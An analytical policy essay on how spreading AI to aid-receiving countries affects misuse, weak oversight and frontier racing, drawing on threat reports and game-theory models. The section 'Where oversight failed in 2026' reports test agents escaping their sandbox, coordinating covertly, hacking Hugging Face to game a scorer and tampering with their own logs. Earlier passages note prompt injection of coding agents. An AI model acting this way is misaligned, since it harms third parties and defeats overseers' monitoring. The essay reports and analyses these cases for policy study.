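OpenAI and Google regularly report on the attackers they find using their models. Four of the ten cases that OpenAI described in June 2025 probably originated in China, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). The other cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included operations from Cambodia and apparently the Philippines, and others possibly linked to Russia and Iran. Google reported in late 2025 that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using its Gemini model at every stage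 of their attacks.

| Where the users were | What they used AI for | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Covert propaganda, surveillance of critics, espionage | American models, often through software that hides the user's location; Chinese open-weight models |
| North Korea and Iran | Studying targets, writing deceptive emails, stealing data | Hosted access to Gemini |
| Russia | Propaganda, help with writing malware | Hosted access to ChatGPT |
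| Cambodia | Romance scams and fake law firms | Hosted access to ChatGPT |
| The Philippines | Mass political comments | Hosted access to ChatGPT |

None of these users seems to have depended on an aid programme. China builds its own leading models, and no donor is likely to give North Korea a data centre. Cambodia and the Philippines are more typical of countries that receive AI aid, but the people misusing AI there for fraud and spam were already customers.

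AI also did little at first to change what attackers could do. OpenAI found in October 2025 that most had added AI to old methods to work faster and had not gained new offensive abilities, according to *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described teams that ran open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. The refusal barely hindered the operators, but the campaign also achieved very little, since most of the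 posts that OpenAI found had drawn no reaction.

OpenAI knew about those local models only because the user pasted the reports into ChatGPT. Its investigators can see only activity on its own service, so they can't count people who use only open-weight models on private hardware. Google sees somewhat more because its security firm, Mandiant, also investigates break-ins. The counts are also not a random sample. OpenAI considers looking for misuse by authoritarian governments part of its mission, which may be one reason China features so often.

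Google considers the cost of the best models and of powerful computers one of the main barriers for people who want to use AI in attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers get round this barrier by theft. The news channel NTN24, in *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, describes criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts to run AI at the victims' expense, sometimes at a cost of over $100,000 in a single day. A new national data centre with weak security would be an attractive target, so a donor that pays for the machines but not for people to guard them could end up supplying computing power to criminals.

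### How much AI adds to an attack

A holder's *p* combines the chance of trying to cause a catastrophe with the chance of succeeding. AI mostly affects the chance of succeeding. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much better people do with the technology than without it.

The best evidence on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use frontier language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, the volunteers worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts on five tasks. These covered the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was one that researchers routinely handle.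 The developers' filters against dangerous biological requests were off.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and got further through almost every procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

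So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and novices could not spot the errors, which helps to explain why the results fell short of the forecasts. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

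The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention. But a terrorist group could also work for years, or recruit someone with a biology degree who could spot a model's mistakes. The trial also can't show what 2026 models can do, because the best models the volunteers used date from August 2025, and some only became available partway through. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the tasks the volunteers found hardest. They warn against treating their result as a worst case.

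Results on written tests look more alarming. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some models without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests. The trial shows that such scores can greatly overstate what a beginner achieves in the lab, but it is much weaker evidence about people who are already trained, who are more likely to produce a working weapon.

Even modest uplift matters if many people receive it. In the earlier example, 20 holders at 0.1% each made a yearly risk of 2%. If a better model multiplied each holder's chance by 1.4, the total would rise to about 2.8%. Adding ten new holders instead would raise it to about 3%. A frontier laboratory that upgrades a model for its existing users can therefore add almost as much risk as a donor that gives new users access.

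In computer security, the evidence of uplift comes from real attacks and has grown quickly. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet) that it believed criminals had developed with AI. They had planned to use it on a mass scale, according to Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits*, and Google may have stopped them in time. In September, Help Net Security reported that an attacker had used an AI coding assistant to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

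Google said at that point that it had not yet seen anyone attack real targets with a fully autonomous system. Two months later it had found a program, exploit_agent, that did most of what it had been watching for. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the program studies each security update to popular software, works out which flaw it fixes and attacks sites that have not yet installed the update. No human directs these steps. According to NTN24, the program can use both frontier models and models that run on the attacker's own machines.

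So far, AI has mostly made attackers faster. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says they still target known, unpatched flaws, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Zero-day exploits, which use previously unknown flaws, rose only from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although there were 22 in August. These figures cover attacks of every kind, so AI may account for only part of the rise.

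These attacks stole data and broke into websites, but a global catastrophe would require lasting damage to essential systems in many countries at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one way this could begin. Attackers could switch huge numbers of digital thermostats on and off together, causing surges that burn out electrical transformers, which can take years to replace. The threat reports describe nothing near that scale. The evidence of uplift is stronger in computer security than in biology, but biology offers the more direct route to mass death.

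### The case for restriction

Hendrycks and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, would treat large states differently from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states). They argue that large states can deter one another, partly by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Rogue actors are less predictable, so it is safer to limit what they can do.

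The proposed controls cover chips, model weights and access to models. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track each chip's location and send inspectors to verify it. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Developers would guard their model weights against hackers, spies and their own staff. Companies that provide access to models would screen out harmful requests, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

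Hendrycks and colleagues' main reason is that attackers often have the advantage. A cure for a new pathogen takes longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread. Power and water systems may run outdated software for years because operators cannot shut them down to install updates. Where defenders have the advantage, Hendrycks and colleagues would spread the technology widely. They accept that a web browser such as Chrome is easier to defend because it receives frequent updates. Their position is therefore compatible with most AI aid to poor countries, such as AI for clinics or farms.

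The best argument for restriction, though, is that publishing a model's weights can't be undone. If a developer holds back weights that turn out to be safe, it can publish them a year later and the world loses a year of benefits, but nobody can take back published weights that turn out to be dangerous. This is a strong reason for caution with an unpublished frontier model, but it doesn't apply to a model that is already on the internet.

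The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants much wider limits. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argue that governments should build the means to halt frontier development everywhere, and eventually use them. They worry most about loss of control, but also about misuse. They expect developers to publish highly capable models if governments keep regulation light, and they doubt that investment in defence could keep up with biological weapons.

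Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures and rate misuse risk as high under light regulation and low in the other three. In one of those three, the United States races to establish control over AI worldwide, and they rate the risks of war and of harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, as high. They rate both risks lower under a coordinated halt, but admit that it would be hard to achieve. Although these ratings are their own judgments, they are a useful warning, from people who favour strict limits, that a policy can keep AI from terrorists and still make the world more dangerous.

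The usual reply is that restriction cannot last long. Training is getting cheaper, and the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on some tasks. People also get around providers' attempts to exclude them. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who hid their location to reach ChatGPT and asked it for help designing systems to monitor social media. Google concedes that it cannot directly prevent attackers from building their own AI tools.

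This is good evidence against relying on account bans to stop propaganda and fraud, where a mediocre model is good enough, but weaker evidence against guarding the few models and large clusters that could provide new capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want fewer chips to reach smugglers, though they don't expect perfect control. By the formula above, if all holders are equally dangerous, keeping half of them out roughly halves the risk for as long as the barrier lasts. Even a temporary barrier gives defenders time to prepare. But a control that only moves people from monitored accounts to private copies of open models does little to reduce the risk and leaves investigators with less to see.

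### When the recipient government is the misuser

A government can also use AI against its own people or critics abroad. The Chinese user in OpenAI's case described a staff of 300 in one province who used thousands of fake accounts to harass dissidents and get their social media accounts suspended. The user said operators had spread a false obituary of one critic, with pictures of a gravestone, and had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate another. OpenAI could match some, but not all, of these claims to material online.

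Repression of this kind can ruin or end many lives without being a global catastrophe, because the harm falls mainly on one country's citizens and exiles. In a very large country, deaths could even pass the lower threshold of 10 million while the rest of the world remained largely unharmed. Donors should care about this harm whether or not it counts as a global catastrophe. If a police force wants help tracking protesters, that is a good reason to refuse a transfer on human-rights grounds, even if refusing doesn't reduce global catastrophic risk.

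A government's misuse of AI becomes a global danger when its effects cross borders on a large scale. The clearest case is a government that uses AI to develop a biological weapon, which could escape or spread far beyond its target. A censorship system could also do wide damage by accident if it silenced the doctors who first reported a new epidemic and delayed the response elsewhere.

The other possibility is lasting worldwide tyranny. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state with a decisive lead in AI could impose its terms on the rest of the world and use surveillance to make its rule impossible to overthrow. Such a lead would take far more computing power than any aid programme offers, so this danger comes almost entirely from the states at the frontier rather than the countries that receive aid.

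## Weaker oversight of AI systems in use

AI can also do harm that nobody intends, and how much it does depends heavily on who supervises it. Supervisors test a system before people rely on it, watch it while it runs, report what goes wrong, and switch it off if they must. A ministry that acquires an AI system may have nobody who can do any of this. The fear is that as AI spreads to more countries, the number of systems in use will grow much faster than the number of people able to supervise them.

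Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, argued in November 2026 that the debate pays too little attention to such places. He told Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that the risks of frontier models are important but that AI risks "do not arise only at the frontier" and can arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, accountability or understanding of the local context. This is clearly true of harm in general, but it is harder to say whether a badly run system far from the frontier could contribute to a global catastrophe.

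Weaker oversight matters most for agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as running code or making payments. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person usually still has to act on it, but an agent may act before anyone checks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of them failing to do so is accumulating.

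The level of access determines how much of the supervision falls to the recipient. A provider of hosted access can share the work, although it may know nothing about the clinic or power station using the system. With open weights, the operator has to do all four jobs alone.

### How a local failure could cross a border

For a poorly supervised system to cause a global catastrophe, it must fail badly, nobody must stop it in time, and the damage must spread abroad on a huge scale:

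*Risk = chance of a serious failure × chance that nobody stops it in time × chance that the harm spreads worldwide*

Testing makes serious failures less likely, while monitoring and an off switch make it more likely that an operator stops them in time. Suppose one operator stops 90% of serious failures in time and another stops 30%. The same system is then seven times as dangerous under the second operator, because 70% of its serious failures continue instead of 10%. But this difference adds almost nothing to global catastrophic risk if the system is a translation tool in a tax office, which has hardly any way to cause a worldwide disaster, however badly the office runs it.

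The harm could spread in at least four ways. The best documented is an agent breaking into other people's computers, which happened several times in 2026. An agent on the internet can reach a server abroad as easily as one in its own country. But the known cases mostly involved very capable models under test, so it is still conjecture that an agent in a poorly supervised office would do the same.

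Unmonitored servers could also be used to run dangerous models, or could host an agent that has escaped its operator's control. Criminals already run AI on stolen cloud accounts. OpenAI's agents also got into other people's computing environments during their attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service. There is no such evidence that an agent has gone further and moved into a neglected data centre to keep working from there.

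A failure in one country could also disrupt others through infrastructure that crosses borders, such as power grids and payment networks. Firms already let AI agents make real decisions and, in some cases, spend money, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Outsiders can also hijack agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites tests in which attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. But these were attacks on programming tools. To damage essential systems in many countries, an agent's failure would also have to get past manual controls and the equipment that isolates faulty sections of a grid, and no such failure is known to have happened.

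Many ministries could rely on the same flawed model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the three largest companies have over 60% of the market for models that other software accesses through a paid interface. If ten ministries use one model with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that disables it, all ten could fail on the same day. Ten unrelated systems that each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year would almost never all fail in the same year.

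A shared flaw would matter most in something like disease surveillance. The panel reports that machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The world eradicated smallpox decades ago, so a single new case would be a global emergency, and a health service that relied on such a translation could lose days in responding. This delay is hypothetical, and doctors who had seen the patient might well notice the error.

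In all four cases, there is some evidence for the early steps but none for harm on the scale of a global catastrophe. The lack of evidence for such harm is only weakly reassuring, because agents have not been in wide use for long.

### Who can test, watch and respond

Few governments have an office that can test advanced models. In November 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate such models, began with ten members: the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union (American National Standards Institute, 2024). Even counting every EU country, the network covered only 35 of the UN's 193 member states. Kenya was the only African member, and there were no members from Latin America. More governments have probably created institutes since.

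Membership in the network is a poor guide to what an institute can do. Two months before the launch, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, found many of the institutes still at an early stage, and only the British one had published evaluations. The network had secured just over $11 million for research, about a ninth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The American aid agency USAID had promised $3.8 million, and the US government closed it the following year. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still described the network and other international forums on AI as partial and ad hoc.

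Even a well-staffed institute lacks some of the information it needs. According to the panel, the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests. Some can also recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not predict how they behave afterwards. Researchers can look for hidden behaviour by examining a model's internal workings, but with closed models they need the developer's permission. Open weights let a university in any country do this work, which partly makes up for having no provider to monitor how the models are used.

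A country also cannot rely entirely on tests done elsewhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, setting and users, because a model that works well in one place may fail in another. Language is the clearest example, since developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. UNIN notes that a model's safeguards also work less well in some languages. The panel wants governments to test models in local languages and dialects before public services use them.

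The gap is widest in incident response. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Development Report 2026 figures that Gill cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The World Bank classifies about two dozen countries as low-income, so most of them must have none. These teams handle incidents such as cybersecurity breaches, so the figures measure readiness for AI failures only indirectly. But if an AI agent on a server in one of these countries attacked a hospital abroad, the hospital's investigators might have nobody there to contact for help.

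Wealth does not guarantee supervision either. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports OECD figures showing that 83% of its member countries, most of them rich, have bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a public body uses an AI system.

### Where oversight failed in 2026

The serious known cases of AI agents acting without authorisation began at well-resourced laboratories and their contractors, rather than in countries without safety institutes. This suggests that weak national institutions have not been the main cause of dangerous failures so far.

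The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the agents escaped their test environment and used a file-sharing system as a message board. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found that 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages there. About 700 joined the attack. They could already produce the test's answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get it to accept those answers.

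The dates that Forlini and Axios give show how slowly the information moved.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 8–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
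| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | The public, though not who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data | OpenAI still thought of itself as a customer |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepted responsibility in public | Everyone |

OpenAI had monitoring tools and specialist staff, and it received a warning more than three weeks before it identified its agents as the attackers. Part of the failure was poor judgment by the staff who saw the June alert and decided the test could continue. There were also technical failures. The agents tampered with records of their own actions and, on OpenAI's internal systems, could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for part of the security monitoring tool. OpenAI had made the problem worse in training by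 sometimes rewarding models that reached a goal by unintended means.

By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to discover the intrusion on its own, and for several days nobody could tell it who the intruder was.

Other incidents took longer to be disclosed. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reports. In June an agent entered an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Australia was a founding member of the safety institutes network, but a safety institute can hardly respond to an incident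 before someone reports it.

These cases are strong evidence that money and expertise do not guarantee control, but much weaker evidence that agents are safer elsewhere. A case becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI system and discloses it. If poorly monitored organisations had ten such incidents in a year, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

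The laboratories could also reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI gave investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts and, according to OpenAI (2026), hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. A ministry that kept no logs might see only that its files had vanished, and might blame an ordinary hacker.

Laboratories probably do have more incidents than other organisations, though, because they test the strongest models, often with some safeguards turned off, on tasks that call for hacking. OpenAI also let the agents do far more reasoning than its products allow, on problems that may have been impossible to solve. A health service's appointment assistant works under none of these conditions. The published cases don't show how much of the difference comes from these conditions and how much from better detection, so nobody can say how many incidents elsewhere have gone unnoticed.

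### Does aid spread systems or supervisors?

On one reading of this evidence, AI is spreading faster than governments can supervise it, and donors should slow down. If OpenAI could miss what its own agents were doing, a government with no evaluators and no response team would probably miss more. Each new deployment adds to what governments must supervise, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 that they are too often "playing catch-up", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

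The opposing view is that capacity building helps countries supervise AI systems they would have even without aid. Boechat reports that 16.2% of working-age people in the global South used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 28.8% in the global North. Few of the users in the South can have needed a donor. If aid stopped, most of them would carry on, but their governments would have fewer people trained to test the systems they use. Gill wants governments to put more money into national evaluation capacity and to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

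At the Barbados summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread, especially in the global South, needed to speed up. Microsoft sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in that spread. An article in Tech Policy Press criticizes the UN for treating the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable.

That objection is stronger for some uses than for others. Students will use chatbots whatever donors do. But a ministry needs a budget and a contract before it can let an AI agent manage hospital supplies or benefit payments, and in a poor country it may also need a donor. In such cases aid can create a deployment that would not otherwise exist, so the donor cannot claim that it is only supervising something that would have happened anyway.

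Aid reduces unstopped failures only if it improves supervision enough to outweigh the systems it adds. Suppose that without aid a country would run 100 comparable systems and stop 30% of serious failures in time. If aid adds 20 more systems, supervisors must stop at least 42% of serious failures to leave fewer unstopped than there would be without aid. A programme that pays only for the systems would increase unstopped failures by a fifth, while one that also pays for two evaluators and an incident team might reach the 42% needed.

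How much risk weak oversight adds also depends on the kind of system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that in high-stakes fields such as medicine, AI built for one task is easier to govern than general-purpose AI, partly because existing regulations already fit it. Most aid-funded systems are built for one task or are modest adaptations of existing models, so they probably add little to catastrophic risk even where oversight is poor. An AI agent with broad permissions on a government network would add more.

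At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that the ability to switch a system off should be a condition of purchase, and that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, Berliner Zeitung reports. An off switch would help with systems that Barbados buys, but not with an agent that attacks from someone else's servers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To deal with such an attack, Barbados would need people able to detect it and a laboratory abroad that noticed what its agent was doing and told them promptly.

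## Whether wider access slows or speeds the race to build frontier AI

Supervision slows a developer down, so a laboratory that thinks a rival is close behind has a reason to test less and release sooner. How careful it is therefore depends partly on how many serious competitors it has and how badly each of them wants to win. Spreading AI to more countries could change both, by producing new competitors or by satisfying governments that would otherwise start their own frontier projects.

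### How competition uses up safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a small model to describe the danger of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, *µ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

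A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as:

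*s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e*

So the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could be completely safe.

More teams usually means a smaller lead. With *n* teams, the average gap between first and second place is *µ*/(*n* + 1). That is *µ*/3 for two teams and *µ*/4 for three, so a third team shrinks the expected lead by a quarter. When *µ* is smaller than *e*, the lead is never large enough for complete safety, and averaging over all possible leads gives:

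*Chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (e(n + 1))*

The table uses an invented *µ* of 0.6.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 77% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% |

A transfer that turned two competitors into three would therefore have to reduce enmity by a quarter to keep the danger the same. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust, joint projects and common aims, but the model contains no estimate of how much any of these would reduce it.

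The figure of a quarter also depends on how much skill matters and what the teams know. If *µ* is 2, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners, an enmity of 1 would have to fall by about 29%. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, enmity would have to fall by a third.

Extra teams can even make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Such limited information is probably the least realistic case for national projects, since governments and companies watch each other's models closely.

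The model assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely as anyone to lead. This is a more serious problem in applying it to aid, because a country opening its first AI centre is nowhere near first or second place. When capabilities are public, the leader responds only to the runner-up, so a team that would come tenth makes no difference.

The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, although allies and adversaries differ. If the same reasoning is applied to each pursuer separately, the leader's safety cannot exceed the smallest ratio of gap to enmity among its pursuers. For example, if a hostile rival with enmity of 1 is 0.3 behind, the leader's safety is limited to 0.3. If an ally with enmity of 0.2 then enters the race 0.1 behind the leader, its ratio is 0.5, so the limit stays at 0.3. But if the leader's government angers the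 ally and its enmity rises to 0.5, the ally's ratio falls to 0.2 and the leader has to cut safety by a third. On this reasoning, a new frontier laboratory in a friendly country may add little danger, but it could add a good deal if the two countries quarrel.

### Sharing technology to keep a rival out

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether the leader in a technology race could get a rival to stop racing by giving it enough technology. They drew on the bargain in which nuclear powers offered civil nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, which is still the version in GovAI's publication list *International institutions and agreements*.

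In the model, a leading state and a lagging one build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Both want to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough so large that it ends the race, but neither knows how many discoveries away it is. Each round has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, cause a failure that harms both states, or do both.
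3. If someone has reached transformative AI, the race ends.
4. If not, the state that knows more decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Both states also benefit from ordinary AI in every round. They split the benefit of knowledge they share, and each keeps the whole benefit of knowledge only it has. The first to reach transformative AI gains in every later round, while the other loses.

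Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested, so the gap between the two states never changes. If the leader ever withholds a discovery, or the laggard ever does research, the deal ends for good and both go back to acting alone. Only this threat enforces the deal, since no court or world government can make either side comply.

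The leader gains because it is sure to finish first and is no longer harmed by the laggard's failures. The laggard gives up any chance of winning but gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research.

A race may be easier to avoid when the gap is larger, because a state that is far enough behind has little hope of winning. Stafford and Trager call this the "hopeless laggard" effect. It holds when ordinary AI brings only modest benefits, since a distant laggard then stops doing research even if the leader shares nothing. It can also hold when failures are very harmful, because the leader is then willing to keep sharing with even a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting.

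When ordinary AI is more valuable, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. The leader will share its technology to stop that research only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. A deal then requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks" effect. In their worked example, a deal is possible at only one size of gap.

| Gap, in discoveries | What the laggard prefers | What the leader prefers | Result |
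|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To race, because it might win | To share | Race |
| 2 | To accept the deal | To share | Deal |
| 3 or more | To accept the deal | To keep its discoveries | Race |

The example also depends on high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's penalty per round from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears the race enough to share. If ordinary AI is valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap, because both states gain too much from their own discoveries to give any up.

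A leader could instead pay the laggard in cash not to race. Cash sometimes works where sharing technology does not, but the leader then keeps pulling ahead and has less and less reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee that the payments will stop, so it may refuse the deal and race while it still has a chance. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again.

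Stafford and Trager mention but do not model another option, in which the leader lets the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works, as a company does when it sells hosted access. This seems closer to giving the laggard cash than to sharing technology. The laggard learns little about building models and falls further behind, and the leader can end the access at any time.

The deal can sometimes hold even when one side can't see everything the other does. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. For some parameter values, cheating still doesn't benefit the laggard, because the breakthrough is far off or failures are damaging. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule instead. This is less stable, because the leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard can't tell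 bad luck from cheating.

This argument is that sharing could slow a race under certain conditions, some of which are demanding. The model includes only two countries, but a third could start racing as soon as the second stopped. It assumes shared technology is safe because the leader has tested it, but an AI system that works safely in one country's language and institutions may not do so in another's. Most frontier knowledge also belongs to private companies. The American government can forbid a company to sell an AI system abroad, but making the company teach a foreign competitor how to build it would probably be much harder.

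Current aid also doesn't require the promise on which the bargain depends. The UN's five tiers of AI maturity lead towards frontier development, and countries can climb them without giving anything up. A leader that shares technology with a capable rival and gets no promise in return only shrinks its own lead.

### Countries that could join the race

Supporters of wider access often warn that countries shut out of AI will resent it and build their own. How likely this is depends on how far behind they are, and most countries that receive AI aid are extremely far behind. A country whose equal share of the proposed UN fund would be about $25 million can't respond to exclusion by training a frontier model, because the computing alone would probably cost hundreds of millions. Stafford and Trager model a laggard that sometimes keeps racing no matter how far behind it is, but they assume it can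 always afford the research, which a government without reliable electricity can't.

The race gives the leaders no reason to offer such countries benefits in exchange for not competing. There are still other reasons to help them, including disease surveillance and fairness, but a donor should not claim that a course for civil servants in a very poor country slows a frontier laboratory.

Poor countries could still affect the race indirectly. If American companies refuse to serve them, these countries can use Chinese models, which may bring Chinese developers customers and influence. This would strengthen an existing competitor without adding a new one. Each country's market is small, so the effect of any one switching is probably small too, but the combined effect of a hundred could matter.

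The argument about resentment applies much better to middle powers such as Canada, France, India and the United Arab Emirates, which have researchers, electricity and enough money for at least one serious attempt at building frontier AI. The Goldilocks result could also matter for roughly these countries, because they are close enough to the frontier to be worth offering a deal and perhaps far enough behind to accept it.

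### When better safety leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, explains how donors' attempts to avoid the whole problem by sharing only safety techniques can go wrong. In its model, two states race to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Both states gradually learn more, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology with no risk.

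Safety research makes each use of the powerful version less dangerous, but it also makes states more willing to use that version. Stafford and colleagues give an example with fairly low enmity, in which the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. When the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, both states can hold back by waiting and, if the laggard catches up, using only the weaker version. If researchers reduce the powerful version's risk to, say, 16%, both states use it at every stage. The risk of a typical deployment then rises from 5% to 16%, even though the powerful version has become safer.

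The effect disappears once states would use the powerful version anyway. Any further safety improvement then reduces the overall danger. Bitter enemies reach this point sooner because they hold back less to begin with. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety technique until it greatly reduces the risk, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states prefer it. They don't conclude that sharing safety research is generally harmful.

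This problem hardly arises for most aid recipients, because they are not choosing between two versions of a frontier system. A ministry that learns to test a medical chatbot in a local language will probably just have a safer chatbot. The warning matters more for the leading developers, and for a middle power that is holding back a powerful model only because it can't yet control it.

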